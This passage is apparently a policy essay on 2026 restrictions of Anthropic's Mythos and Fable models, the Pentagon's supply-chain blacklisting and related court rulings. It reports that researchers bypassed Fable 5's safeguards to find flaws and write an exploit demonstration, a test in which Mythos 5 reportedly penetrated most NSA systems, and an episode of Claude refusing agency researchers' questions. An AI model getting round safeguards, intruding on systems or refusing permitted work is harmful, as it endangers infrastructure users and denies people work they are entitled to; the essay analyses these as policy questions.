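The exceptions matter because the law permits a lot, including the purchase of personal data by agencies for mass analysis. The most specific American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore lets its customer set many of the limits.

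On March 3, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Officials normally use that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. But the armed forces still relied on Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

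### Anthropic chooses the first users of Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave the model to a group it called Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

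One of the unnamed users was the National Security Agency, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The agency belongs to the department that had just blacklisted Anthropic. British intelligence officials said they could use the model through the UK's AI Security Institute.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks in the United States, did not have Mythos two weeks after the launch, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The NSA, which breaks into foreign computers, therefore had the model before CISA, which only defends American ones. Supporters of graded access recommend the opposite order, although the NSA also does defensive work. The reason may have been disorder as much as policy, since the Trump administration had spent a year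 cutting CISA's capacity.

Anthropic also wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns about wider access and believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The government was therefore helping to decide who could use Mythos weeks before it issued any export order.

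On June 2, after more talks with the government, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, which would bring the total to roughly 200. They included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part, and flaws remain dangerous until they are fixed. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this strong. If the number is 200,000, about one in a thousand was on the list.

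### The June order

On June 9 Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The public got Fable 5, the same model with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality quickly, so it switched both versions off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

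The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

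Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the reported technique gave foreigners nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence, and they covered only the examples in Amazon's report. Somebody might still have found a broader way around the safeguards.

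Officials may also have been worried by a reported test of Mythos 5. According to Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had described a controlled test in which the model got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours. This is a secondhand account of a secret test, but if it is accurate, a full bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have been far more dangerous than the one Amazon found.

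Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026), though those parts of the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. Anthropic said the order applied only to foreign nationals, so the NSA probably lost access because Anthropic had turned the model off for everyone.

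On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). That was roughly half the number previously in the programme, and partners in other countries had to wait.

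The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access immediately. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government about the remaining American and foreign partners.

| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use the latest Mythos model |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, reportedly including the NSA |
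| June 2 | Anthropic, after talks with the government | About 200, once the new partners met security requirements |
| June 12 | The government, whose order led Anthropic to shut the model off | No customers, by Anthropic's account |
| June 26 | The government | About 100 organisations in the United States |
| June 30 | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | Those organisations at first, with others to follow |
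| November | Anthropic | Security teams and life scientists whose applications it approves |

Anthropic made several concessions in June. It trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It promised officials earlier access to models that matter for national security, time to test the safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses and a "significant" amount of computing power.

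These promises could make it harder for Anthropic to hide what its models can do, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted. They also give the government an early look at tools its agencies may want to use. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order followed no clear or transparent process. Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That test is much vaguer than Amodei's proposal to limit a regulator to four dangers.

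### Approved customers at OpenAI

As with Planet's satellite pictures, officials influenced OpenAI's releases with a request, without any order. OpenAI announced on June 26 that it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners that the government had approved. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that OpenAI did this at the administration's request and planned to make the model more widely available within weeks. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best models.

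In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but reserved its strongest cyber functions for a small group. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic has since switched from inviting users to accepting applications. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which the company offered in November at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), down from $25 for Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Anthropic can therefore normally see the work of users who gain access.

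Ordinary users lose little outside the blocked subjects, at least by Anthropic's own measurements. On a set of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Restricted models are also no longer always more capable than ordinary ones. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells with safeguards, rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known software flaws when the company switched those safeguards off, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which it had reserved for vetted organisations. Restriction increasingly depends on classifiers that limit what each customer can ask, because unvetted customers already use models that would be dangerous without those classifiers.

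### The Pentagon dispute in court

Anthropic had to challenge its blacklisting in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the first designation, finding that it violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers but could not tell military contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

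On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That act covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao decided that the broader wording did not require bad intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought it did, and dissented.

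The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. But the judges thought Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates were enough.

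They also found that the department had skipped steps the law required before it acted, but called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. They thought the department had reacted to the failed contract talks, whereas Lin thought it wanted to make an example of the company.

The ruling is a problem for Forethought's proposals to train military AI to obey the law and to limit government use by contract. A supplier that does either now risks exclusion, because the government can present a refusal as a defect in the product. An army has good reasons to want weapons that work when it needs them, but an AI system can't refuse to help with a coup unless it is able to refuse its commanders.

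On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had appeared by late November.

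The two sides also describe the original dispute differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions Anthropic has described. He added that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities", which doesn't rule out other uses.

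Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford the loss because it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in, so Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of what most companies would do.

### Whether open-weight models filled the gap

The June order worked because one company could switch the models off. Nobody could have switched off Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights people had already downloaded. While Fable 5 was unavailable, a foreign programmer could still use Kimi K2.7, and Anthropic says it could find the same flaws.

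Americans also had reasons to turn to Chinese models. The shutdown showed every business relying on a closed model that it could lose access on a Friday evening. The best-documented switch had a different cause. Hugging Face's staff switched after the July attack because American models had refused to help them. That one emergency doesn't show how many customers switched for good, and many stayed with models they found more capable.

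How long a restriction can keep an ability scarce depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that these models generally lag by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

If the institute's range holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar skill would be on the internet between early August and early November 2026. This projection is rough because the range is based on past models, and Mythos Preview may have been too large a jump for others to match at the usual pace. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

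On either estimate, the restriction gives defenders months to prepare. That may be enough for Microsoft to repair a flaw and send the fix to its customers, but a hospital with old, unmaintained equipment could still be exposed when the first open-weight equivalent appears.

American policy has so far mostly favoured open weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting advanced models exempted weights that anyone could already download, and the Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models but left the decision to them. So the government restricted Fable 5, which had safeguards, but did not restrict open-weight models with similar abilities in the reported tasks. It could do little about models people had already downloaded, but it could still try to stop American companies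 from using or hosting Chinese models.

Anthropic did not sign the letter of July 24, 2026, in which more than 20 companies asked the government not to do that. Its absence fits both Amodei's warnings about open weights and his company's commercial interest. Microsoft and Nvidia did sign. They had been among the first companies to get Mythos, so they were defending open models while using a stronger closed one that most of their competitors couldn't get.

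### How the predictions held up

Supporters of restriction predicted that it would give defenders a head start, and to some extent it did. The first partners found thousands of serious flaws before the public had a comparable model. How many attacks this prevented is much harder to say. Anthropic can count the requests its classifiers block, but it deliberately set them to block many harmless ones, so the count would greatly exaggerate the number of attackers. A better measure would be how many of these flaws companies fixed before criminals exploited them.

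Howard predicted that governments and large firms would end up with the best AI while everyone else got a limited service. The list of Mythos users looks a lot like what he predicted, and from June officials had a say in who was on it. But the gap has been smaller than he expected. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and its successor is nearly as good outside the blocked subjects.

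He also paid less attention to the possibility that the holders would fight one another. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Another part of the government then took away a model that NSA staff were using. The government didn't hold the models, but it had great power over access to them because it could threaten the company that did.

The events of 2026 hardly test the shift argument's claim about abuse. Nobody has shown that an agency or a Glasswing partner abused Mythos, but most of the original users are unnamed, and the NSA does not publish what it does with its tools. Rudd's reported test is almost the only public hint, and it concerned the agency's own systems. Polish prosecutors disclosed how many people the state had monitored with Pegasus only years after the monitoring began, once voters had replaced the government responsible. A few months without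 reports of misuse is therefore weak evidence that nobody has misused Mythos.

The events of June strongly supported the dispersal argument's claim that people are safer with a model that no supplier can withdraw. But there was no sign that open weights deterred a government from anything. The clearest attempt to restrain the state came from a company whose model, Claude, was closed. The company could refuse the Pentagon because it controlled the terms of use. If Claude's weights had been public, the armed forces could have downloaded the model and retrained it to stop refusing.

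Competition among closed developers creates a similar difficulty. It protects customers from being cut off, but it makes any one developer's refusal easier for the government to ignore. Suppose each company with a strong enough model has an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous government request, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 51% with three companies and 11% with ten. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by looking for other AI providers.

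People who want to restrict access and also limit the holder were right that a holder's promises are not enough. Anthropic's terms restrained the Pentagon for a while, and an independent judge stopped part of the retaliation. But the appeals court let the government exclude a supplier over its restrictions, and the June order began and ended without any published standard for when officials may shut off a model. Most of the limits on the government that this position calls for are still not in place, even though the access restrictions arrived in 2026.
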